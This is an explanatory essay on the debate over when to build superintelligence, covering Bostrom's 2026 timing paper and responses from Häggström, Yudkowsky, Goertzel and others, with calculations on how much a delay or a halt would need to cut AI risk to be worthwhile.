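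Bostrom's 2026 paper departs less from his earlier views than it seems to. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) called it a "striking evolution" from the caution of his 2014 book, but he had said in 2003 that people who care only about those now alive should put more emphasis on speed. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to part of the 2014 book, he made the same point there. The 2026 paper left the interests of possible future people for later work and did not claim to settle what anyone should do.

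The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless read it as mostly an argument for rushing. In *Full speed ahead*, he called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 and feared that an AI catastrophe would kill him before he was 65, so he was thinking of his own life as well as the distant future.

### Do people now alive care about the future?

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued mostly about whether anyone should reason this way. One compared Bostrom's starting point to the outlook of someone who does not want to die and does not care whether avoiding death kills others. The reader added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the view as a complete ethics, but thought it could be part of a better one.

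The example of earlier generations is only partly fair, since a faint hope of immortality would have justified only a small risk. But if those generations had used this method, they would have given no weight to the people alive today, and that is a serious objection to it.

Another reader pointed out that existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, which a calculation based on how long they live leaves out. How strongly they want these things is less clear. One participant thought almost any politician would call it a disaster if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Another cited survey research by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

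This affects the answer even for people who do not accept Bostrom's astronomical figures. If they value humanity's survival as much as all present lives, the fall in risk needed to justify a year's delay halves, from 0.6 to 0.3 percentage points. If they value it nine times as much as those lives, the required fall is about 0.06 points.

At the January debate Yudkowsky said that he and the others differed in their predictions, not their values. The arithmetic partly supports him. Someone as pessimistic as he is can favour delay without giving any weight to future people, if waiting lowers the risk even slightly. More and Goertzel have given no serious figure for the risk, but their argument holds only if the risk is low or waiting does little to reduce it. Values matter most between these positions, where a delay might lower the risk by less than half a percentage point.

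It is also unclear whether waiting would lower the risk. Yudkowsky would use the time to enhance human intelligence, but Goertzel wants to study working systems, and a halt would deprive him of them. Binder adds that better safety techniques may tempt selfish developers to launch sooner, because people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk than is best for humanity.

### Would a halt hold?

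In 2010 Goertzel was certain that humanity would never voluntarily stop developing AI. That is hard to reconcile with his remark about his grandmother, because calls for a halt can delay her treatment only if a halt is possible. His strongest reply is that careful developers might stop while careless ones continued, which would gain little time and make the outcome worse.

*What if we just didn't build AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that many people take the arrival of AGI for granted. It argues that waiting to build AGI until people are far more confident of its safety is an obvious solution, though not an easy one. Biologists voluntarily postponed their riskiest experiments in the 1970s, but only for a short time, and they gave up far less money than AI companies would.

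The calculation can also include the chance that a halt hands the lead to less careful developers. Suppose a one-year halt that holds lowers AI risk from 20% to 18%. If it fails, a less careful group launches AI on the original date with a risk of 25%. The halt then saves lives on average only if it has at least a 78% chance of holding. If the less careful group's AI were no riskier than anyone else's, a failed halt would do no harm, and even a small chance of success would be enough.

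Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again later, when it would do more good.

He thinks the safest way for a leading company to pause is to give up some of its lead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. He estimates that current leads are only a few months, so it cannot last long. A government moratorium could last longer but might leave other countries free to continue. An international ban could stop them too, but it would require strict enforcement and carry a greater risk of becoming permanent.

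Yudkowsky accepts the loss of life that delay would bring. According to Mindplex, he would consider his proposed treaty a success if humanity survived, even if enforcing it led to a conventional war. Among people now alive, a war that killed 62 million would take about as many lives as another year of delay. More's fear that enforcement would require a worldwide authoritarian regime is a separate objection from Goertzel's, because it applies best to a halt strict enough to last.

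Bostrom also considers a smaller agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. In the starting case of a 20% risk, a six-month suspension would lead to about 31 million deaths and would have to lower the risk by about 0.3 percentage points to make up for them.
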